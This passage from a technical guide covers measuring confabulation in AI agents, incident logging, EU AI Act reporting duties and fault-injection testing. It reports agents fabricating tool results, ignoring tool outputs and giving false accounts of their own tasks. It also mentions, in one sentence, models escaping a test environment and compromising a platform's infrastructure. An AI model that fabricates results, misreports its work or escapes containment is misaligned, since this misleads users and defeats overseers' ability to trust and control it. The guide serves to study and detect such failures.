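| Claude Fable 5 (max) | earlier | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% |

Fable 5.2's net score on the benchmark, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, so it answered about 12% incorrectly, which is about 57% of the 21% it didn't get right. Mistaking that 57% for the share of all questions answered incorrectly would overestimate the share almost fivefold. Gemini 4 Carbon's wrong answers can't exceed 4% of all questions, whatever its accuracy.

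The figures for the two older models come from Artificial Analysis (2026). Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was nine points higher than Fable 5's, but its shares of wrong and correct answers rose equally, by less than two points each.

None of these rates predicts how often a refund agent will confabulate, because the agent is supposed to take its facts from tools.

### Invented tool results in 13 models

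Gurram first published the study of simulated tools in April 2026 and has since revised it. It also measured how often 13 agents reported a tool result without having executed any call. The runs came from an experiment that put a wrong argument into the agent's first tool call, but an agent that never called a tool was unaffected by this. A rule in ordinary code labelled each run, and a judge model gave a second estimate. These are six of the 13 models:

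| Model | Runs with a tool call | Fabricated, by rule | Fabricated, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 5% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.5% | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under the rule, fabrication rates ranged from 0% to 42.5% of runs across all 13. The high rates were caused by the harness, the software that ran the agents. The agents requested tools by writing an action as text, which the harness should have executed before returning the result. But if a model wrote an action and a final answer in the same response, the harness accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the action. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model made no call. The answer then stated whatever result the model had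 predicted.

The same model can behave very differently with a different interface. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with native function calling, where the model sends a tool request in a separate structured form. Gurram suggests using native function calling, stopping generation after an action, or rejecting any final answer that follows an unexecuted action. The simulated tools probably did not cause the fabrication. In a pilot with four OpenAI models on other tasks, agents fabricated in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

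The models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the cause could recur in any system that parses actions out of text. An operator who sees a high confabulation rate should first check the traces for actions the software never executed.

The study also shows why each role needs its own correction. Over all runs without a tool call, the judge confirmed 96% of the rule's flags (its precision), but the rule found only 66% of the cases that the judge flagged. The rule and the judge gave the same rate for GPT-4o-mini, but the judge's rate was much higher for Gemini-2.0-Flash, so a single correction factor would be wrong for at least one of them. Gurram calls the judge's rates provisional because no person has checked them.

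### Skipped tools, ignored results and invented details

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether models use what a tool returns. The benchmark has 1,000 single-turn tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, which returns a different value from the one the model is likely to remember, such as an unexpected share price. An answer with the remembered value shows that the model did not rely on the tool. The other 250 tasks need no tool.

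Each answer to a task that needs a tool gets one of four labels: correct, Tool-Skip (no executed call), Result-Ignore (a call whose result the answer does not use) or Output-Fabrication (a call, plus invented details that the tool did not return). On tasks that don't need a tool, the main failure is Unnecessary-Tool-Use. A rule in code and two judge models with different prompts each label every answer, and the majority label is final.

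| Model | Correct | Tool skipped | Result ignored | Output fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

Grok-4.3 had the best result of the 19 models. Llama-3.1-8B also called a tool on 98% of the tasks that needed none, while most models did so on fewer than 2%. Without the two Llama models, the median rate of ignored results, as measured by the rule, was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, so a company has to measure its own traffic.

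The low fabrication rates in the last column cover only some confabulation. Soni's label applies only after a tool call, whereas Gurram counts a run as fabricated only if the agent received no tool output. Two models that Soni left out of the ranking never executed a call, yet several of their answers cited a tool and gave plausible values. Soni labels these answers Tool-Skip. A model that ignored a tool result may also have stated a remembered value as fact. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share of answers with unsupported content could therefore be anywhere from 2.4% to 24.2%, the total of its three failure types. To find the real figure, an operator would have to split the skipped and ignored cases into honest refusals and inventions.

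The labels are fairly reliable. The two judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.77. Their agreement with the rule was lower, at about 0.65, mostly because the rule rejected correct paraphrases. Together the judges overruled the rule in 8.4% of cases, which raised the average share of correct answers from 71% to 75%. Soni acknowledges that the judges may share blind spots. All the tools in the benchmark work, so it can't show what agents make up after a tool fails.

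### Whether abstaining makes the rate useless

A confabulation rate is flawed as a main metric because an agent that declines every request scores a perfect zero. Small models already benefit from this flaw on public leaderboards. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

Gurram's experiment with a runtime monitor shows how easily abstention can look like an improvement. The monitor withheld suspicious answers from GPT-4o-mini, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer, as scored by a judge model, fell from 53.7% to 32.0%. But the monitor withheld a third of all answers, and withholding the same number at random would have reduced the share to 35.7%, so most of the gain came from answering less. When the more reliable validator scored the answers, the monitor did worse than random selection. Of the 186 tasks on which it withheld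 an answer, the unmonitored agent had got 100 wrong, while random selection would be expected to catch 130.

Dropping the metric would create the opposite problem. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that scoring only correct answers encourages models to guess, since a wrong answer costs nothing. An example in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows how much accuracy alone can hide:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
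|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. More recently, Claude Opus 5 was seven points more accurate than its predecessor, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains that the model answers more often when uncertain.

The objection holds for a confabulation rate reported alone, but not for one reported with task success and abstention. A shop can also use the three figures to decide how cautious its agents should be. Suppose one version of the refund system confabulates in 2% of requests and passes 4% to a person, while a more cautious version confabulates in 0.5% and passes on 30%. If each request passed to a person costs 5 euros in staff time, the cautious version costs 130 euros more per hundred requests and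 avoids 1.5 confabulations. It is worth using only if the average confabulation costs the shop more than about 87 euros, slightly more than the price of the kettle.

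## Logging and reviewing confabulation incidents

To correct the message that a particular customer received and explain why the agent generated it, the shop needs more than a confabulation rate. It has to treat the case as an incident and give it a record, a severity rating and a review.

### From a flag to an incident

A flag is a suspicion that an output is wrong. Flags can come from several sources, each with its own blind spots:

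| Source | Example | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Code finds a date in a message that appears in no tool result | Claims that nobody wrote a check for |
| User reports | A customer asks why a refund has not arrived | Errors that customers can't see or that favour them |
| Downstream errors | The accounts software finds no payment for a reference | Claims that no other software uses |
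| Audits | A reviewer reads a random sample of runs | Rare cases, if the sample is small |

The shop then takes each flag through the same steps:

1. Save the full trace before the logging system deletes it.
2. Merge flags about the same output, and start with those that involve money or safety.
3. Compare the exact claim with everything the agent had received when it generated the output. If the evidence supports the claim, close the flag as a false alarm.
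4. Assign a severity.
5. Find the cause, and everything else the false claim affected.
6. Correct the records, tell the people who relied on the claim, and change the system.
7. Build a regression test from the case, to detect the failure if it returns.

False alarms should stay in the log, because the shop needs their number to correct the judge's error rate.

Severity depends on what the claim led to, however implausible the claim itself was. A scale for the shop could have four levels:

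| Level | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A check stopped the claim before anyone used it | Code blocks an invented refund of 79.00 euros |
| 2 | The claim reached a person or another role but caused no loss | A customer receives a false arrival date |
| 3 | The claim caused a loss that the shop can reverse | The shop pays an invented amount and later corrects it |
| 4 | The claim caused serious or irreversible harm | The reply writer calls a cracked kettle safe, and it scalds the customer |

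The shop could also raise the level by one if the same cause affected more than ten customers.

### A record for an invented refund date

Suppose the reply writer confirmed the refund for order A-1047 on 25 November and added that the money would arrive by 30 November. On 1 December the customer wrote that it had not. The finished record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Incident | INC-0212, opened 1 December 2026, 09:10 |
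| Output | Run `run-88140`, reply writer, first attempt, 25 November, 14:10 |
| Versions | Instructions `reply-14`, schema `reply-5`, model name from the provider's response |
| Exact claim | "The money will be in your account by 30 November." |
| Evidence the agent had | Response from `issue_refund`: amount, reference, status `accepted`, no date. Refund rules: no payment time |
| Label | Unsupported; the output passed its schema |
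| Found by | Customer |
| Time unnoticed | 5 days 19 hours |
| Cause | Invention |
| Why nobody noticed sooner | The code checked amounts and order numbers but not dates |
| Other affected runs | 11 |
| Severity | 2, raised to 3 because 12 customers received a false date |
| Correction | New message to all 12; false dates marked in the ticket system |
| Fix | Instructions `reply-15`; new check for dates that appear in no evidence |
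| Regression test | `test-0212`: fails with `reply-14`, passes with `reply-15` |
| Reviewers | Two, with the same label and cause |

An incident report should quote the agent's claim exactly, because a summary such as "wrong refund information" would make the claim impossible to recheck. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, a study of failures in one production agent system, Wu (2026) argues that a report must also record how long the failure went unnoticed and who finally noticed it, because for silent failures these two fields hold most of the information that engineers can use.

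### Why the agent's own account is not enough

If an investigator asked the reply writer why it gave that date, the model would generate a new answer from whatever the software put in its input, and that answer could be as unsupported as the date.

Wu documents a case in which an agent gave a false account of its own task. A watchdog, a program that monitors other programs, sent the user an alert, and the software stored it among the chat messages as if the assistant had written it. After 36 minutes, the user asked about software architecture, which had nothing to do with the alert. The agent replied that it had "received the system alert follow-up task", which the user had never assigned, and told the user to change a macOS security setting. An incident record based on the agent's reply would have listed this nonexistent task as the cause. The actual cause, found in the logs, was that alerts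 and conversation shared a history.

Conventional programs can misreport their own actions just as badly. In another of Wu's cases, a weekly review job wrote `"llm": true` to its status file even though its model call had failed. The record should therefore rely on events logged by a component other than the one under investigation, such as the payment system's entry for a refund.

Even an independent log can be incomplete. While Wu was investigating a failing backup, the operating system silently denied the diagnostic tools access, and the software recorded their empty output as normal. A trace may also be missing a call to `issue_refund` that the refund agent did make, so the shop should check the payment system before it concludes that the agent invented a payment.

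### Two reviewers and Cohen's kappa

Even with a complete trace, people can disagree about whether the evidence supports a claim. Two reviewers should therefore label each case without seeing each other's answers, and a third person should settle disagreements.

The share of cases on which two reviewers agree can be misleading, because reviewers who both answer "no" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

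$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each reviewer gave out the same number of each label at random. The table has two invented samples of 100 outputs:

| | Flagged outputs | Random outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers label it confabulation | 40 | 2 |
| Only reviewer A does | 6 | 5 |
| Only reviewer B does | 4 | 5 |
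| Neither does | 50 | 88 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50.5% | 87.0% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

In the flagged sample, reviewer A labels 46% as confabulation and reviewer B 44%, so

$$p_e = 0.46 \times 0.44 + 0.54 \times 0.56 = 0.505 \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.505}{1 - 0.505} = 0.80$$

The random sample has the same 90% agreement, but almost all of it comes from outputs that are obviously fine. Of the 12 outputs that at least one reviewer called confabulation, both reviewers gave only two that label. A kappa this low usually means the labelling instructions are unclear, and the shop should rewrite them before it trusts the labels. Kappa also depends on how common confabulation is in the sample, so the shop should not compare values from flagged and random outputs.

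Reviewers can agree closely and still be wrong. The labellers in Gurram's study of simulated tools reached a kappa of 0.88 but made the same errors, because none of them had seen the correct tool results.

### What caused the claim

Reviewers should also label the cause, since the repair depends on it. Three categories cover most cases:

| Cause | Test | Example | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
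| Missing evidence | The task required the value, but the agent had not received it | `get_order` returns no amount, and the lookup agent reports 79.00 | Repair the tool, or let the agent report that the value is unavailable |
| Ignored evidence | The agent had received the right value and stated another | The record has 84.00, and the agent reports 48.00 | Have code copy the value |
| Invention | Nothing in the task required the claim | The reply writer adds an arrival date | Limit what the role may state, and check for violations |

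If the customer had asked when the money would arrive, the same false date would count as missing evidence, and a better fix would be to get the date from the payment provider. An agent that never called the right tool also lacks evidence, but because of its own omission, so the record should include whether the agent made the call.

When reviewing incidents, Wu looks for three layers of cause: a trigger that starts the failure, an amplifier that spreads it and a concealer that hides it. These layers are a useful addition to the table because the concealer is often the easiest to fix. In INC-0212, a check for dates would have caught the false claim regardless of what made the model generate it. Wu found that in every failure that recurred, only the trigger had been fixed.

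### Finding other copies and testing the repair

A false claim can spread beyond the run that produced it. The shop should search for other messages with unsupported dates, for agents that received this message as input, and for every place the software stored it, including tickets, summaries and the agents' long-term memory.

Stored copies of a confabulated date are the most dangerous because a grounding check can later count them as evidence. When the customer writes again on 1 December, the coordinating program might load the ticket history into the reply writer's input. The history would include the false date of 30 November, so a grounding check would find that date supported. The shop should delete the stored date or mark it as false, and grounding checks should not accept an agent's earlier statements as evidence.

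Wu's system now removes alerts from the chat history before the model receives it, and labels each source with one of five levels of credibility. The instructions also forbid specific fabrications seen in past incidents. After these changes, the targeted kinds of fabrication fell by 53% to 92% in one job. This is a before-and-after comparison on a single system, so other changes may have contributed.

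The regression test feeds the incident's stored inputs to the repaired reply writer and checks the new message for dates that the evidence doesn't contain. One pass is weak evidence because the original failure was intermittent. If 12 of 400 refund messages had a false date, the failure rate was 3%, and a single rerun would probably pass even without a repair. By the rule of three, the shop needs about 3/0.03 = 100 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the repair didn't work. It should spread these over all 12 cases, since some inputs may cause the error more often than others.

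The test also has to fail with the old instructions, or it may not be testing anything. Wu found 67 checks that had passed every time for months because they executed an empty string. Wu discovered them only after deliberately breaking the system to test a new check, which did not fire.

### Eight weeks of silent failures in one agent runtime

Wu studied a personal assistant that has run continuously on one Mac since March 2026. It connects language models to WhatsApp and Discord through OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as a nightly digest of the user's notes. One person operates it, using Anthropic's Claude as a coding assistant, while the agent mainly uses a Qwen model. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests, each checking a small piece of code, and 827 automated checks of its configuration and behaviour.

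The study covers 22 incidents from 9 April to 2 June that reached production, went unnoticed while every automatic indicator looked healthy, and ended with a full written review. Each review had to trace the chain from trigger to symptom, reconstruct the timeline, explain why the failure happened when it did, and add new checks. Wu then grouped the incidents by how the error had escaped notice. An earlier grouping by bug location had been useless because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs.

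| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Quirks of the environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text tool that behaves differently on macOS stopped a monitoring script for seven days |
| B. Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A parser relied on line positions, so one line missing from a model's output shifted every later field |
| C. Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | An exhausted quota reached the operator only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
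| D. Fabrication | 4 | A job turned error messages into a report about a platform crisis |
| E. Skipped steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

In these incidents, Wu counted at least 28 cases where an error signal existed but never reached a person in a usable form. The silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The longest was the failing backup, whose cause turned up in the operating system's log only after the data had ruled out six successive hypotheses.

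The invented platform crisis in class D began with a malformed character in scraped text, which made a model request fail. A logging function wrote the error to the same output channel as the data, so error messages filled the cache that should have held summaries of notes. The next call prompted the model for themes across those notes, and it produced an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. A three-character change fixed the fault by sending the log output to a separate channel.

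Wu calls this pattern "fail-plausible" and defines it as a model turning an internal error into convincing false content. Only three of the four class D incidents fit that definition. In the fourth, the weekly review job, an ordinary script wrote the misleading text after the model call failed. The study is therefore mostly about silent failures in general, and only a small part concerns confabulation.

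A person reading the system's output caught about 70% of the silent failures, often because something looked odd, such as a digest that seemed shallow. If 70% means 15 of 22, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 84%. Unit tests caught almost none, partly because a bug caught by a test never became a silent incident. But some tests could not have helped, such as a suite that passed 12 tests with a heading format that the production code never used.

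Wu also added a daily job in which a model criticises the previous day's output. The job found real problems, including a fabrication and two bugs in itself, but it also reported a truncation that had not happened. The operator spent half an hour each week reading the output as a user, and still found more problems this way than the automated tools did.

Halfway through, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether automated checks could have caught them. The existing checks would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check the relevant aspect of the system. The checks added afterwards would block at least half of similar failures in 13 of the 15 cases. Wu concludes that audits prevent old failures from returning but do not predict new ones.

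This goes further than the data allow. The sample excludes any incident that the checks prevented, so the selection nearly guarantees a prevention rate of zero, as it does for the unit tests. The 13 of 15 is also a judgement by the people who built the checks, not a count of failures that the checks later blocked. A stronger finding is that bugs recurred when the lesson from them remained a single fix, in one case at eight places within two days, but none recurred once a scanner searched the whole code base for them.

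Wu acknowledges other limits. The operator and the coding assistant classified the incidents without independent reviewers or a measure of agreement (kappa), and the assistant also helped write the reviews and the paper. Failures still undetected in June are missing, so the longest may have gone unnoticed for more than 60 days. This operator may have been unusually attentive. A company with thousands of customers can't read everything its agents send, so it might find a far smaller share of its failures that way.

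### Estimating the incidents nobody found

To estimate how often its agents confabulate, the shop needs the random sample of outputs from its confabulation measurement, because an incident count can rise for other reasons. If the shop logs six incidents in October and 12 in November, its agents may have become worse, its traffic may have doubled, or it may have added a button for reporting errors. One incident can also include many false messages, as INC-0212 did with 12. Wu's 22 incidents don't give a rate either, because the paper does not report the number of runs.

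Two detection channels can still give an estimate of how many cases both of them missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake: they mark the fish in one catch and count how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose automatic checks find 30 messages with a confabulation, customers report 20, and 12 messages are on both lists. The checks found 12 of the 20 that customers reported, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all cases, the total is 30/0.6 = 50. In general,

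$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers found by each channel and $m$ is the overlap. The two channels together found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 messages, so they missed about 12.

With small numbers, the Chapman version of the formula is less biased:

$$\hat N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{31 \times 21}{13} - 1 \approx 49$$

The approximate 95% interval is 37 to 61. The shop has already found 38, so it could have missed anywhere from zero to about 23.

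The method assumes that the two channels find messages independently, which is often false. Both channels find a wrong amount more easily than a vague promise, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If a check blocks a message, no customer can report it, which makes the estimate too high. The shop should therefore count only messages that customers received.

Some false claims may be undetectable through either channel. Suppose 60 more messages falsely stated that the shop had informed a manufacturer. If no check covered this claim and customers had no way to know it was false, the estimate would still be about 49. Reviewers who read a random sample of messages with full traces are a much better second channel, because their chance of reading a message does not depend on what the checks can detect.

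### Reporting duties

The EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop an AI system or put it on the market under their name, to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Serious incidents include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The harm can be indirect, so a confabulated statement could qualify if someone acts on it and such harm results.

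The high-risk uses include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The shop's refund system is probably not one of them, and a false refund date would not be serious enough anyway. A similar group of agents that assessed welfare applications could be covered.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out Article 73, which contains the duty, with this year's amendments. A provider has to report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any event within these limits after becoming aware of the incident:

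| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider may submit an incomplete first report. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system while investigating in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A team that wants to rewrite an agent's instructions to test a theory would therefore have to notify the authorities first.

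Reports normally go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. Under the amended law, with some exceptions, they go instead to the EU's AI Office if the same company developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. A company that only uses another firm's system has a shorter deadline in practice. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, it should inform the provider within 24 hours (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025).

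The starting date of Article 73 is disputed. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems without naming Article 73. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka (Latvia's central bank) also applies the later dates to incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, lists the duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for most of the regulated products. The central bank's reading seems more plausible, because the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk. A manufacturer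 of such products should still take legal advice now.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, which does not apply to a company that only rents a model. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, describe OpenAI's recent disclosure to the AI Office after its models escaped a test environment in July and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

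In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its 2024 generative AI profile suggests that an incident report include at least the reporter, the system, the date, a description and the impacts. It also recommends a review after each incident to see whether the response worked. NIST calls monitoring after deployment, including incident monitoring, "a crucial practice". But after three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for more guidance on how to do it, so for now each company has to choose its own severity levels and review procedure.

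## Building a degradation test

A degradation test introduces faults on purpose, such as an order record without an amount, and compares the system's behaviour with and without them. This covers faults that have not occurred in production and so are missing from the incident log.

A degradation test relies on fault injection, which engineers have long used on conventional systems. They cause faults deliberately because, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for. Chaos engineering applies the same idea to live systems. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) cites Netflix's Chaos Monkey, which randomly shuts down servers to check that the system can start new ones. Newer infrastructure tools such as Chaos Mesh and Gremlin also test whether a system withstands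 a fault, but *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) points out that they don't measure how an agent responds to it. A refund system that stayed online would therefore pass their tests even if it paid invented amounts.

### From a fault list to a result

A test of the refund system takes six steps:

1. Collect stored requests with known right outcomes, and run them without faults.
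2. List the faults to test.
3. Choose where each fault enters: a model call, a tool call, a message between agents, stored memory or the user's input.
4. Set how severe each fault is and how long it lasts.
5. Run every request with and without the fault, several times if outcomes vary.
6. Confirm from the trace that the fault fired, and label the outcome.

The fault-free baseline should include the injection software, in case that software changes the results. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* therefore used three conditions: no injector, an injector that passed everything through unchanged, and an injector that applied faults. The first two gave similar scores.

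*SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) injects a fault only into tasks that the agent has already solved without one. This excludes tasks that are too hard for the agent, but a single clean success may be luck. Some tasks that passed once would fail on a second run even without the fault, and the test would wrongly attribute those failures to it. The shop can avoid this by running the clean version again alongside the faulty one.

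The fault list can follow AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, which distinguishes component failures, coordination breakdowns and business process disruptions. Teams most often miss process disruptions because every component still works. For example, the shop's finance department might start requiring approval for refunds above 50 euros and take two days to give it. Each fault should first have its own test, because you can't tell which fault caused the damage in a run with three.

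### How long a fault lasts and how often it occurs

A fault's persistence determines what a good response looks like:

| Persistence | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | `get_order` times out once | Retry |
| Intermittent | `get_order` fails on some calls for an hour | Retry a few times, then pass the case to a person |
| Permanent | `get_order` refuses access until someone renews a password | Stop and report the problem |

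A test with only one-off faults would reward an agent that retries forever. In one case from the MCP study, all three tools refused access. The agent identified a possible permission problem but kept retrying with small changes and never produced an answer. The test therefore needs persistent faults too, which means the injector has to keep a record of what it has done. The injector in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* intercepts the first call to the chosen tool, and the persistence setting determines what happens to later calls.

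Many tests set intensity as a probability $\lambda$ that any one call fails. In a run with $n$ calls and independent faults, the chance of at least one fault is

$$1-(1-\lambda)^n$$

If the test injects a fault into each call independently with probability $\lambda$ = 0.2, an agent that makes two calls has a 36% chance of receiving at least one fault, and an agent that makes ten has an 89% chance. The same setting tests the second agent much more harshly, so a comparison needs the number of faults each agent actually received.

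Running the test at several intensities shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses at some point. *Beyond Success Rate* (Lewandowska) raised the share of faulty calls from 10% to 50%, and GPT-4 Turbo's success rate fell fairly steadily from 78.2% to 58.7%. That model is long out of date, but the procedure still applies. A fault can also be too mild to test anything. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo) slowed a tool in 45 runs with a 60-second limit, and the agents waited and answered correctly every time.

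### Five outcomes and two metrics

Each run gets one of five labels:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | The shop pays 84.00 euros and confirms it |
| Correct but reduced | The shop pays 84.00 euros and says truthfully that it can't send the invoice the customer also wanted |
| Honest failure | The shop pays nothing, says that it can't open the order record and passes the case to a person |
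| Silent failure | The customer reads that the refund is on its way, but the shop has paid nothing |
| Harmful action | The shop pays an invented amount |

The label should reflect the worst thing that happened in the run, even if the last message is accurate. In one of He and colleagues' tests, an airline tool reported that it had changed a booking when it had not. In 27 runs, the agent relied on the false report and saw the real booking only afterwards. By the end of 26 of those runs, the agent no longer endorsed the report, but that didn't undo what it had already done or told the customer.

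Code can assign most labels by comparing the final state of the database with the expected one. Judge models are riskier because they may confuse the presence of a fault with reliance on it. In a test by He and colleagues, one judge that was given a description of the fault wrongly reported reliance in 16 of 20 runs where the agent had not relied on the false information.

The labels give two metrics. If $S_0$ is the success rate without faults and $S_f$ the rate with them, counting correct and reduced outcomes as successes, then

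$$\text{drop in task success} = S_0 - S_f$$

$$\text{safe-failure share} = \frac{\text{honest failures}}{\text{honest failures} + \text{silent failures} + \text{harmful actions}}$$

Suppose the shop runs 100 stored requests without a fault, with a one-off timeout in `get_order`, and with a one-off record that lacks the amount:

| Outcome | No fault | Timeout | Amount missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94 | 86 | 66 |
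| Correct but reduced | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Honest failure | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Silent failure | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Harmful action | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Drop in task success | – | 6 points | 26 points |
| Safe-failure share | 75% | 90% | 40% |

The missing amount is much more dangerous than the timeout, although a single retry would have fixed either one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides the two success rates instead of subtracting them, which makes it easier to compare systems with different baselines. Here the ratio is 90/96 = 0.94 for the timeout and 70/96 = 0.73 for the missing amount.

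Like the confabulation rate, the safe-failure share can look perfect if a system declines every request, so it should be reported with the underlying counts. The 90% for the timeout comes from only ten failures, and its 95% interval runs from 60% to 98%. Finding no harmful actions in 100 runs is also weak evidence, since by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 3%.

### Comparing the same requests with McNemar's test

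The timeout lowered success from 96 to 90 requests out of 100, but agents vary from run to run, so the drop could be chance. Because both conditions used the same requests, the shop can compare them in pairs:

| | Succeeds with the timeout | Fails with the timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without a fault | 88 | 8 |
| Fails without a fault | 2 | 2 |

McNemar's test uses only the ten requests whose result changed. The other 90 were easy enough or hard enough to end the same way in both conditions. If the timeout made no difference, each of the ten would be equally likely to have changed for better or for worse, like a coin toss. With $b$ changes for the worse and $c$ for the better, the two-sided probability of a split at least this uneven is

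$$p = \frac{2}{2^{\,b+c}}\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i} = \frac{2\,(1+10+45)}{1024} = 0.11$$

when $b$ and $c$ differ. A split of eight to two is therefore not convincing evidence that the timeout does harm. If six requests had got worse and none better, the drop would still be six points, but $p$ would be 0.03. For the missing amount, 27 requests got worse and one got better, and chance is not a credible explanation ($p$ < 0.000001).

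If five or fewer results change, $p$ can't fall below 0.05, even if all of them change in the same direction. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared two models on questions with complete, incomplete, conflicting or missing context, and had to leave out the test where fewer than five results differed. Even a gap of 14.3 percentage points on incomplete context gave a $p$ of 0.39. The library in *evalci* (2026) uses the exact formula below 25 changed pairs and an approximation above that.

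McNemar's test also assumes independent pairs, so if the shop runs every request three times per condition, it should first reduce the three results to one, for example by majority vote.

### Runs in which the fault never fired

A fault in `get_order` can't affect a run that never calls `get_order`. Suppose 20 of the 100 runs with the missing amount never called it and ended as they would have without the fault. The whole 26-point drop then comes from the other 80 runs, where the drop is 32.5 points. The shop would also have learned that its lookup agent sometimes skips the order record, which is a separate defect.

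In the MCP study, 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition received no fault. In 29 of them, the agent made no tool call, and in the other 26, the injector had selected an intermittent fault that never fired. Leaving out all 55 raises the loss in task score from 60% to 67%.

Both figures are correct, but the second compares groups that are no longer equivalent, because the agent's own choices helped determine which runs stayed in. The omitted runs scored lower even without faults (7.61 out of 10, compared with 8.15 for the rest). The main result should therefore include every run assigned to the fault condition. A second result should cover only the runs that received a fault, and the number that never received one should be reported separately.

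Mixing up these groups can make an agent look more robust than it is. When Iannillo's study injected a hang, where the tool never responds, every correct answer came from an agent that had not called the blocked tool. Two of the evaluators in Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing* obscure this difference by giving the same score, 0.5 out of 1, when no failure occurs and when an agent's response to a real failure is mediocre.

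Even when a fault has fired, the trace must support the tester's conclusion. In He and colleagues' airline test, agents relied on the false success report in 101 of 141 runs. Most of these runs don't show agents ignoring evidence, because the agent had seen the unchanged booking beforehand in only 17 of them. In another 27 it saw the booking too late, and in 57 it never looked. In a matched comparison, removing a cue to read the booking back raised reliance on the false report from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. The more useful lesson for the shop is to have its agents, or preferably its code, check a record after changing it.

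### A fault mix from 1,774 repositories

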